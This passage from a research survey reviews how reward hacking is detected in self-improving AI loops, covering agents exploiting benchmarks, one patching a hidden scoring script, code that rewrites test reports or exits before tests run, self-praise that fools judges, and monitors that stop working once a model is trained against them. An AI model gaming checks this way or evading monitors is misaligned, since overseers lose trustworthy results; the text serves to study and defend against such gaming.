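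The study also tested whether the agent could catch the problem itself. In an intervention called retrospection, the model reviewed the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it suspected that it was, the loop added a warning to later prompts. Retrospection did not change the score or add tests. In some runs it ran at random after a fixed share of steps, and in others whenever the visible score beat its previous best. The table shows the resulting hacking rates across the three models.

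| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. Each KernelBench figure covers nearly 400 runs, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 17 to 19 points. But there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15 percent of steps should help when 10 and 20 percent do not, so it is doubtful that the benefit would appear elsewhere. The ALE-Bench figures are less certain because they cover only 10 problems. An operator could check the loop whenever the visible score jumps, but these results favor running a hidden test over asking the agent.

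### A lineage of agents that exploited less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found exploitation declining. Four of its five authors had worked on the earlier code-agent study. The experiment used two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for machine learning and algorithm problems, guided by visible scores. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's program, and a rewrite replaces the current version only if it raises the inner agent's average result on hidden data.

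In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected in this run and two others had beaten the current version on the visible score, so a loop that relied on that score would have accepted them.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which the outer loop had never used for selection. They compared each kernel's speedup in isolation with its speedup inside a training program, for 38 pairs of kernel and program. The starting agent exploited the isolated measurement in 55 percent of pairs, an agent from the middle of the lineage in 39 percent, and the final agent in 32 percent. An agent that engineers had developed over two years did so in 39 percent.

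This doesn't contradict the growth between 10 and 100 steps, because that growth occurred within runs of unchanged agents, while this comparison is between different agents that each had 20 steps. The definition of a hack also differs. Here it means a kernel that ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation and then either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

The evidence for the decline is limited. The rates represent 21 of the 38 pairs for the starting agent and 12 for the final one, a difference of about two standard errors if the pairs are independent. Both rates come from a single lineage. Srikanth and colleagues also could not tell which rewrites were responsible. One plausible cause is a reminder, added to every prompt for code, that hidden data would determine the score, along with an instruction to prefer robust solutions. Another change penalized candidates with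 unusually high scores, but a replay of the runs showed that it never altered a selection.

The hidden grade had become the outer loop's proxy score, so proof of improvement had to come from elsewhere. The final agent beat the starting agent on four other benchmarks. It also contained a patch to a hidden scoring script, which had been failing every test case whenever one failed. The patch fixed this bug, but an agent that can change how a hidden test runs could also change its result. Operators should keep both the scoring code and the test data out of the agent's reach.

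### Results that are too good to be true

Some scores are suspicious even without a hidden test, because nothing legitimate could produce them. For GPU kernels, the hardware sets such a limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the shortest possible running time for each task from the amount of work it requires:

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ peak computing rate) and (bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth)

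One of their kernels, from the Jamba language model, has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the lower limit on the kernel's runtime. If the kernel appears to finish in 0.03 milliseconds, it has skipped some of the work, or the timer or the calculated limit is wrong.

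The limit can be wrong because the calculation uses only the size of the input data, not its values. If the data are repetitive, for example, a kernel may legitimately take shortcuts that the formula doesn't allow for. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation.

The check also misses a lot, because a kernel can run ten times faster than the standard implementation and still be more than ten times slower than the limit. A faked tenfold speedup could easily pass. Lin and colleagues combined the limit with automatic checks, a model that reviewed the code, and human review of the best candidates. They report that 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions were flagged for reward hacking.

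A perfect validation score on a noisy prediction problem nearly always means that something has gone wrong. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a bug in an agent's evaluation code gave perfect scores on any data and ruined all later progress.

### An experiment on reused validation data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues use AIRA2, a system of agents that enter Kaggle machine learning competitions, to study what goes wrong in long searches. Earlier systems of this type had improved for some hours and then got worse on the hidden test data. Researchers generally blamed overfitting, meaning that by repeatedly selecting on the same validation data, the search had adapted to that sample. The team designed AIRA2 to test this explanation.

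It divides the labeled data for each competition into three parts:

- 80 percent for training, which the agents can see in full
- 10 percent for guiding the search, with labels that the agents cannot see
- 10 percent for choosing the final submission, which neither the agents nor the search uses

The split stays the same throughout a run and across repeated runs. Agents submit each solution to a separate program, which tests it on the search data and returns only the score. The competition's own test data provides the gold score.

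The researchers first recreated the older setup, in which each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score. Performance on the test data peaked early and then declined, as in the earlier work. When they switched to the fixed, hidden scoring, performance kept improving. The table shows the average position on the human leaderboard, where 100 is best.

| Scoring method | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
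|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed hidden scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The standard errors are about 4 points, so the self-reporting runs clearly stopped improving after 24 hours, but the table's half-point drop is too small to confirm a decline.

The last step tested for overfitting directly. If the search had overfit to its 10 percent of the data, choosing the final submission on that same data should give steadily worse test results as the search continues. The results kept improving, and choosing on the untouched 10 percent made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorization, caused the earlier declines. They add that overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

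A fixed split reduces noise because every candidate faces the same easy and hard examples. Suppose two models are both 80 percent accurate. If each is tested on its own sample of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If both are tested on the same 1,000 examples, and exactly one of them is right on 5 percent of those, the standard error is 0.7 points. A search that compares hundreds of candidates on different samples will keep selecting ones that happened to get easier examples, as in the prompt-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang studied.

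However, the new scoring method fixed the data split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents at the same time. This also removed errors like the bug that gave perfect scores. That bug was a systematic fault that the search could exploit, so "noise" does not describe everything the new method removed. The experiment gives good evidence against memorization as the main cause, but it does not distinguish the effect of lucky splits from that of faulty scoring code.

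### Choosing the final submission

Unreliable validation scores also do damage at the end of a search, when the agent chooses which solution to submit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured this on MLE-bench, the collection of Kaggle competitions that AIRA2's tasks also came from. It compared the submission that had the best agent-reported validation score to the one that did best on the hidden test.

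When an agent made a series of independent attempts over 24 hours, the chosen submission ranked 6.8 percentile points below the best one available. When it worked in one continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that an agent in a single session reuses the same validation procedure, which makes its scores easier to compare. This explanation fits the AIRA2 result.

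Running more sessions in parallel made it harder to choose the best submission. On 14 competitions, going from one session to three parallel sessions raised the best available result from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen submission improved only from 66.5 to 67.8. When the three sessions could also message each other, the chosen submission fell to 58.9, almost 10 points below the best available.

These differences somewhat overstate what better selection could achieve. The submission with the highest test score owes part of that score to luck on the test data, which no validation method can predict. Hambardzumyan and colleagues still found a difference of about 4 points after 24 hours with their fixed hidden scoring.

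### A search that overfitted six models

Reused validation data can fail badly under other conditions. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They asked a coding agent to find a way to choose 32 of the benchmark's 107 tasks and predict a model's full score from its results on them.

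The agent received the results of six models. To validate a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models, measured its error in predicting the sixth, and repeated this until each model had been left out once. The agent saw the average error and tried again. A seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, provided the gold score.

Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00, so the search did not make the method more useful. The final test used only one model, which leaves the true error for new models uncertain, but the gap between the test and validation errors is too large for this uncertainty to change the conclusion.

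Leaving out one model at a time did not protect against this, because it hid the left-out model's results only from the fitting step. The agent that designed the methods had the results of all six models. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and many of these subsets will match the scores of six known models almost perfectly by coincidence.

The AIRA2 searches had better protection than the benchmark search in several ways. Their agents never saw the labels of the search data, and competition datasets usually contain far more than six examples. The six cases in the benchmark search were whole models, and models with similar training tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so they may provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

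### How much each query reveals

A standard result in statistics shows how these factors combine. Suppose someone fixes a single model in advance and tests it on n independent examples. The probability that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If a loop could end with any of m different models, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most m times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives:

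ε = √(ln(2m/δ) ÷ 2n)

The error therefore shrinks as the number of examples grows, and increases slowly with the number of models the loop could end with. That number depends on how much feedback the loop gets from the validation data. With no feedback, the loop ends with the same model whatever the data contain. Each answer can change what the loop does next, and more detailed answers allow more possible next steps.

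The table applies the formula to 50 submissions, 5,000 validation examples and a 95 percent guarantee. The loop has unrestricted access to the training data but gets information about the validation data only through the stated feedback.

| Feedback after each submission | Guaranteed maximum error (points) |
|---|---|
| None, one model fixed in advance | 1.9 |
| Better than the previous best or not, ending after 7 improvements | 4.7 |
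| Better than the previous best or not | 6 |
| Exact accuracy | 21 |

With six examples, by contrast, the guaranteed maximum error is 55 points, even for a single method fixed in advance. The formula therefore offers no protection for the benchmark search, even if we ignore that the agent had the data itself.

Statisticians used this reasoning to design safer ways of reusing data before language model agents existed. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, compares each result on the training data with the same result on the reserved data. If the two roughly agree, the method reports only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the reserved data. If they disagree, it reports the reserved result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. Each deduction is also a warning that the analyst has overfitted the training data.

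Also in 2015, Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competition leaderboards. A new submission changes the displayed score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and the displayed score is rounded. Competitors therefore can't learn from the tiny differences between similar submissions, which are mostly noise.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version with Claude-based research agents. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, which included image classification, language modeling and reward modeling, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw exact scores. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the guarantee.

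Withholding the exact score therefore cost these agents nothing. This may not hold for software tasks, where an agent often has to know which test failed in order to fix its program. An operator can still give full details of the visible tests and limit what the loop learns about the hidden ones. (A later section covers statistical tests for confirming each change before a loop accepts it.)

### Why exact scores often do little harm

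The agents that saw exact scores did not overfit noticeably either, even after up to several hundred rounds, although the formula guarantees very little in that case. The guarantee has to cover even the worst possible loop, which would use every digit of every score to adapt to the validation data. Bertran and colleagues argue that real research agents use far less of that information, because a successful strategy usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size.

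In one test, an agent searched for a good model using the validation scores. Another agent summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, with no access to the validation data or the first agent's code, then tried to reproduce the result using only that summary and the training data. Anything the search had learned from the validation data therefore had to fit into the summary.

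In 38 of 41 cases, the reproduced model matched the original to within 5 percent or beat it. With an empty summary, the fresh agent got no further than the first round of the original search, so the short summaries carried useful information. For one language model, a 16-token summary was enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and two details of the network's design.

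This argument suggests a way to detect memorization. If a model scores well because it has memorized validation examples, a short summary can't hold what it memorized, so a fresh agent working from the summary should fail to reproduce the score. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. Many agents trained on the validation examples. Of the 102 models saved during the runs, 38 had a validation score more than 10 percent better than their held-out score.

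A fresh agent then tried to reproduce each model from a 128-token summary. The detector flagged a model if its reproduction had a validation score more than 5 percent worse than the original's. It flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64, for a recall of 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of 9 percent.

The detector needs no reserved data, because it compares two models on the validation set the loop has already used. However, an agent must train a new model for every check. These agents had also overfitted unusually blatantly, and more than a third of the models in the test were overfitted. If only 5 percent were, almost two-thirds of the alarms would be false at the same error rates.

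Reproduction also misses exploits that are easy to describe. The instruction to use a stock preamble in Wahi's document-review loop is only a few words long, so a fresh agent could follow it and get the same inflated score. The reusable holdout and the Ladder would miss it too, because all three methods check only whether a score would hold up on new data of the same kind.

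## Shifts in what the loop produces

Some loops have no gold scores, held-out judges or hidden tests, all of which take effort to set up. Their operators can still track how the outputs change, using anything from word counts to the model's internal activity. These signals don't measure quality, so they help only if exploitation looks unusual and genuine improvement does not, which is often not the case.

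### Length, formatting and variety

The simplest approach is to count surface features in each round's output, such as words, headings, stock phrases or sentences in which the model praises its own answer, and compare the counts with those from the first round. This would have detected several of the loops described earlier, including Su's run, in which short factual answers gained headings and made-up "key context".

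Answers tend to get longer when a rubric mostly rewards including things, as the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did. During training, the share of these inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for criteria requiring correctness or the absence of something fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to make more factual claims. A stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion about safety, and extra formatting can satisfy one about style. Self-praise can also raise scores. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *AdvancedIF* (2025), which found models writing long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the judges applying a rubric.

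No natural threshold separates normal drift from exploitation. Suppose each round produces 400 answers that average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100. The difference in mean length between two rounds then has a standard error of about 7 words, so a rise of 15 words is statistically significant. Adding one useful example to each answer would add more words than that. A significance test can show that length has changed, but the operator has to read some of the answers to find out why.

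Loss of variety is just as ambiguous. One measure is the probability that two answers to the same question match. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a math problem 40 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers, so two answers match 22 percent of the time. If training leaves the model giving one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the match rate rises to 82 percent, whether the more common answer is right or wrong.

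Counting also can't detect changes in features that nobody thought to track. Wang and colleagues could track the share of responses containing a shortcut because they had planted it. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the wrong answers that fooled the judges became shorter and tidier, so an alarm for growing length would not have gone off.

### KL divergence as a stopping signal

KL divergence covers every change in the model's outputs, so nobody has to choose which features to count. If P is the current model's distribution over outputs and Q is the starting model's, then:

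KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The sum is over all possible outputs x. The usual rule is to stop, or increase a penalty, when the estimated divergence passes a chosen limit. The right limit depends on the loop, as the curves from Gao and colleagues showed. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal run, accuracy fell sharply while the divergence was still close to zero.

A small example shows why the size of the divergence can mislead. Suppose a model shows its working in 10 percent of its answers, and training teaches it to do so every time, with no other change. The divergence is log(1 ÷ 0.1), or 2.3 nats. Now suppose a different loop discovers an exploit that the starting model would have produced once in a million answers, and uses it in 1 percent of answers:

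0.01 × log(0.01 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The helpful change moves the model 28 times as far as the exploit does. Any limit on that distance low enough to catch the exploit would also stop the helpful change almost as soon as it began.

### Large proxy gains at almost no divergence

If an exploit's score is high enough, 1 percent of outputs can dominate the average proxy score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this share can be arbitrarily small when scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any such distribution, any target average and any limit above zero on KL divergence from that distribution, some other distribution reaches the target while staying within the limit.

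The proof picks a high score t and makes scores above it more common, so that they occur with probability c/t for some constant c. Each of these scores is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average, however large t is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly:

(c/t) × log(1 ÷ the original probability of exceeding t)

The cost approaches zero as t increases if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than t. With a light tail, the logarithm grows at least in proportion to t, so the cost does not approach zero.

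The table shows this for c = 10. The scoring error originally exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. The average proxy score rises by about 15 points in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every light-tailed row. If the errors are independent of quality, the average quality does not change.

| Error threshold (t) | New share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
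|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

An operator monitoring KL divergence would see the loop's output move back toward its starting point as the exploit became rarer and more extreme. A cap on the divergence doesn't solve this. Kwa and colleagues argue that a loop at its cap can still raise the proxy score by making its exploits more severe, and can free up some of the allowed divergence by letting ordinary quality decline.

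The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but a real loop may never find one. Its relevance also depends on whether real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1 percent of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might still find worse cases.

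Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in that case, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality, because the features that earned undeserved reward also made the outputs worse.

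### The case for chi-squared divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which hardly grows when a rare output becomes thousands of times more common. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × (P(x) ÷ Q(x)) − 1

In the earlier example, always showing the working gives a chi-squared divergence of 9, while the one-in-a-million exploit gives about 100, so the order is now reversed. In the heavy-tailed table, the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

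A standard inequality explains the advantage. If the scoring errors have standard deviation σ under the starting model, then:

rise in average error ≤ σ√χ²

A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees that little of the proxy's gain comes from error, even when the errors have a heavy tail, as long as their variance is finite. The errors in the table have a variance of 0.75, so inflating the average by 15 points requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. KL divergence gives no such guarantee. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed a chi-squared penalty for training on human preferences in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025).

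Chi-squared divergence has practical drawbacks as an alarm. Its value depends mostly on rare outputs, and a sample of 100 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no case of an exploit that occurs 1 percent of the time. Long outputs can cause false alarms. If a harmless change of style raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05 on average, a 400-token answer becomes e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times more likely than before. Like KL divergence, chi-squared divergence also ignores quality. If the one-in-a-million output were a brilliant solution, the divergence would still be about 100.

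### Outliers in a reward model's representation

Both divergences count every difference in wording as a change, even if nobody would care about it. An alternative is to measure distance in a representation that keeps only what matters to human raters. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that learns such a representation by compressing each answer into a short list of numbers and predicting human preferences from that list alone. Its training objective, called an information bottleneck, favors keeping information that helps the prediction and penalizes keeping anything else.

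Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned the compressed representation into a detector. They first record the representations of the starting model's answers and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a later answer with representation s, they compute the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer lies from the mean, relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer half a unit from the mean has an unremarkable distance of 0.5 if it lies along the first dimension, but a distance of 5 if it lies along the second.

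If the starting representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution (which is separate from chi-squared divergence). The detector flags an answer if fewer than 1 percent of the starting model's answers would be at least as distant. With two dimensions, that means a distance above about 3. The share of flagged answers is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. It should be about 1 percent at the start of training, and Miao and colleagues propose stopping a run early when it rises. However, they discard the most extreme starting answers before fitting the distribution, to make the normal assumption hold. Similar answers could later be flagged even when they are ordinary, so the false alarm rate may be higher than 1 percent.

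Miao and colleagues tested the method with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and answers to prompts from 15 datasets. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting distribution, while normal answers from the same trained models stayed close to it. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups.

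This is the best evidence that exploitation can look unusual while improvement does not. A related training result from Miao and colleagues supports it. They trained one Llama 2 model with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance and another with the usual KL penalty. On prompts asking for help, GPT-4 preferred the Mahalanobis model's answers 57 percent of the time and the KL model's 13 percent, with the rest tied. On prompts that test for harmful answers, it preferred the Mahalanobis model's by only 30 to 24 percent. The KL penalty seems to have suppressed useful changes that the other penalty allowed.

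The evidence is partly circular, though. GPT-4 labeled answers by looking for known symptoms, namely excessive caution, irrelevance, and wordy or repetitive text. These are easy to notice, and both the labels and the detector could miss a persuasive wrong answer. The method also depends on the special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to exploitation. Finally, normal answers stayed close to the starting distribution, but the starting model could already write acceptable answers for this task. A search that finds a new kind of algorithm might produce outliers because it has succeeded.

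### Monitors trained on expected exploits

A detector that learns what particular exploits look like inside the model doesn't have to treat everything unusual as suspicious. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested such a monitor in November that reads the generating model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes each token.

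One experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, in a programming environment with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, quit before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. The prompt described all three and included an instruction not to use them. The original model exploited the tests in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the count was 970.

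The monitor had to be ready before the model learned to cheat, so there were no real examples to train it on. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,000 imitation responses instead. Roughly half used an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and the rest solved the problem without mentioning exploits. The original model processed these texts, and the monitor learned from the resulting activations to recognize passages that adopted or carried out an exploit. It gives each token a score between 0 and 1 and flags a response when at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7.

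On 553 responses from the later model, the monitor flagged all 278 that contained an exploit. It also flagged 14 of the other 275, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Ten of those 14 responses contained reasoning about an exploit, including one that committed to cheating but ended before giving an answer. For a stopping rule, the share of responses flagged matters more than any single alarm. With 200 responses per round and a background rate of 5 percent, a share of 10 percent would be more than three standard errors above the background rate.

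These numbers come from favorable conditions. The test covered one model update and the same three exploits that the imitation responses had demonstrated. The people who designed the prompt for those imitations had already read some of the later model's real responses. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the alarm rule as exploratory. The labels came from a search for code patterns typical of the three exploits, so they would miss other exploits. In one response that counted as honest, the model proposed matching the example inputs and returning stored answers. A version of the monitor trained without labels also grouped exploit-related reasoning together, which might help with unforeseen exploits, but the researchers have not tested it as a detector.

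A monitor can also stop working if the loop trains against it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model directly to lower the monitor's scores, and after 720 steps the monitor no longer flagged known cheating responses. When they instead took reward away from flagged responses, cheating stayed near zero in three runs and the monitor still flagged nearly all the known cases. They do not know whether this result would hold through much longer training. An operator who uses a monitor to shape the reward should therefore keep a separate one for deciding when to stop.

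### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no examples of cheating and no second model. It applies to loops in which a judge scores answers against a written rubric that the generating model doesn't see. The signal measures how differently the model would answer if it could see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The same model then calculates how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is:

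average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.2, so each token is typically about 18 percent less likely without the rubric. The gap is normally negative, but it should move toward zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted.

The stopping rule keeps the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero, so it needs no preset threshold. In all four main runs, this checkpoint was within 100 steps of the one that the held-out panel of judges scored highest. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that the run should stop earlier. With the weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, the gap narrowed until partway through the run, then leveled off or widened again. With the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing until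 the end, as the panel's score kept rising. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but two curves that both rise and then flatten will correlate strongly whatever the cause. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but 100 steps is a wide margin in a run where quality on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200. An operator can recognize a peak only after the run has passed it, so the loop has to save checkpoints.

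The gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric's criteria, so it can't reveal flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept improving even though the panel, judging without the rubric, usually preferred the original model's answers.

### When the text stops changing

A loop that revises in context doesn't change the model's weights, so its operator has no checkpoints to compare. But the operator can compare drafts to see whether the loop is still changing anything. Shrivastava (2026) tested this in June in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, using loops in which a writer model drafts an answer and a critic model suggests changes.

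A small separate model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between consecutive drafts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The basic rule stops the loop when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. A fuller version also has a judge score every draft. According to the paper, this version stops the loop when the text has stopped both changing and improving, but the published code stops it when either condition holds.

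The table compares the rules against a fixed limit of six rounds on 60 questions that require combining facts from several documents. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 1, and the six-round loop averaged 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens used | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Text stops changing or improving | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
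| Always after round 3 | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after round 1 | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Highest-scoring round, chosen afterward | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The basic rule saved 38 percent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. The quality check canceled the savings because judging each draft used more tokens than writing it. A fixed limit of three rounds saved more than the basic rule, and keeping the first draft saved the most and scored highest of the practical options. These questions have short answers, so revision could add little. The last row partly reflects lucky scores from a noisy judge, but it suggests that a better draft often existed and that neither rule selected it.

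Small distances don't even guarantee that the text has settled. In an example from Shrivastava, the question is whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer is "no". The draft grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and then 162. The last revision lengthened it by almost half, yet the distance was only 0.007, so the rule stopped the loop. A word count would have shown that the answer was still growing.

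Convergence means that the loop has stopped making meaningful changes, which can happen at an exploit as easily as at a good answer. Once the essay in the earlier example has grand vocabulary and a moral in every paragraph, the judge may return no further criticisms. Later drafts would then barely differ, the judge's rating would level off near 8.8, and both stopping conditions would be met while the teachers' rating stood at 6.1. Before that point, the exploit is still changing the text and raising the judge's rating, so neither condition is met and the loop continues. A convergence rule can therefore save money on rounds that change nothing, but it gives no reason to trust the final draft.

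## Reading the loop's outputs and logs

Word counts and distances can show that a loop's outputs have changed, but not whether the change is an exploit. To work that out, a person or a model can read the outputs and whatever else the loop recorded, such as commands, scores and written reasoning. Readers can also use their knowledge of the task, which lets them detect exploits in cases where Moya and colleagues proved that verdicts alone cannot.

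### The CHERRL testbed

Wang and colleagues ran their biased-judge experiments in a testbed called CHERRL, which they built partly to check whether a detector could find a known onset. The score in each run was:

proxy score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The four features tested were a family of words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself and a fixed three-part structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). Six of the eight runs led to exploitation. In the other two, the model may have produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

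Onset requires both the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature to reach their thresholds. Because the bonus is worth 0.5, the gap reaches its thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 when 16, 20 and 24 percent of responses earn the bonus. The share thresholds range from 15 to 30 percent. A fixed text search measures the share, so the judge's errors in awarding the bonus can't cause an onset by themselves.

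Neither condition checks whether the ordinary score has stopped rising. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with the word and tone bonuses raised it to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A loop can therefore pass this kind of onset and still end up better than it began, so an alarm that fires exactly at the onset could be a false stop if the gold score was still rising.

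The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding the feature in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The odds were about equal in the three runs with the earliest onsets, all by step 116. In the two runs with the latest onsets, both at step 460 or later, the odds in good responses were only a little over half those in bad ones. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers. It also suggests that the earliest exploits may be the hardest to tell apart from good work.

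### Finding the onset from the record

The detection agent is a language model with tools for reading responses from any step, measuring their features and running Python code. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the ordinary scores or the bonuses. It typically compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut that could explain the difference, measures how common that shortcut was at various steps, and narrows down when it began to spread rapidly. If the evidence doesn't support any explanation, the agent finishes without raising an alarm.

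Wang and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler monitor based on the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. The monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Unlike the agent, it also had access to the monitored model's reasoning.

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Reference onset (interval) | Detection agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
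| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, chosen words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, chosen words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | no alarm |

The agent found all six onsets, and its answers were a total of 120 steps away from the reference points. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, but the shortcut spread slowly in that run and the agent's answer falls inside the interval. Across all six runs, the agent's answers fell outside the intervals by a total of only 11 steps. The step-by-step monitor missed three runs, and giving it the proxy scores did not reduce the misses.

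Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six onsets from the same files, though its estimates were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the underlying model. Some of these errors would cause problems in practice. One version put the HealthBench self-praise onset at step 158, about 300 steps early.

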